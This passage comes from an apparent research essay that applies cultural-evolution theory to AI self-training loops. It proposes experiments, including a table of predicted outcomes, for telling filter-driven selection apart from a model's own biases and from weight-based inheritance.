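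The shape of a trend is a poor guide to whether selection or biased transformation produced it. Selection typically produces an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, while biased transformation produces steady growth that then levels off. But Mesoudi warns that transformation can also produce an S-shaped curve if individuals differ in how strongly they transform what they copy. Experiments that change one part of the loop should be more informative.

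| Change to the loop | If selection dominates | If the model's own pull dominates | If guided variation dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| More candidates per prompt, same number kept | Faster change | No difference | Little difference |
| Same filter, different models | Similar outcomes | Different outcomes | Depends on how each model learns |
| Same model, opposite filters | Opposite outcomes | Similar outcomes | Depends on the feedback |
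| Filter removed after many rounds | Change stops, apart from drift | Return towards the model's habits | Improvement continues if feedback does |
| All candidates equally good | No further change | Change continues | Improvement continues |

The number of candidates is the easiest thing to vary. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of two candidates is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 32 is 2.07 above it. Zhou and colleagues' result is consistent with selection, since extra attempts clearly helped only when the filter was good. Comparing filters that favor opposite traits would be a stronger test, because a model's existing tendencies can help only one of them.

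Repeated runs could also help distinguish selection from biased transformation. In Mesoudi's simulations, isolated groups under selection settled on different solutions, while groups under biased transformation all ended with the same intuitive one. With a little migration between them, the groups under selection converged on the best solution available. A developer could run ten separate loops on a task with several good answers, then let them exchange a few outputs. If the loops' answers differ and become more similar only after the exchange, that would suggest selection. If all ten reach the same answer without any exchange, the model's own bias is the more likely cause, unless one answer was clearly the best.

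Testing dual inheritance would take at least four loops, one for each combination of weights (carried over or reset) and filter (quality or random). If weights are a separate channel, some of the quality filter's gains should survive when the developer deletes the filtered text but keeps the trained model, and some should survive when the developer keeps the text but starts again from the original weights. The filter's effect should also depend on which weights the model inherited. If the gains are the same size whether or not weights carry over, one channel is enough to explain them.
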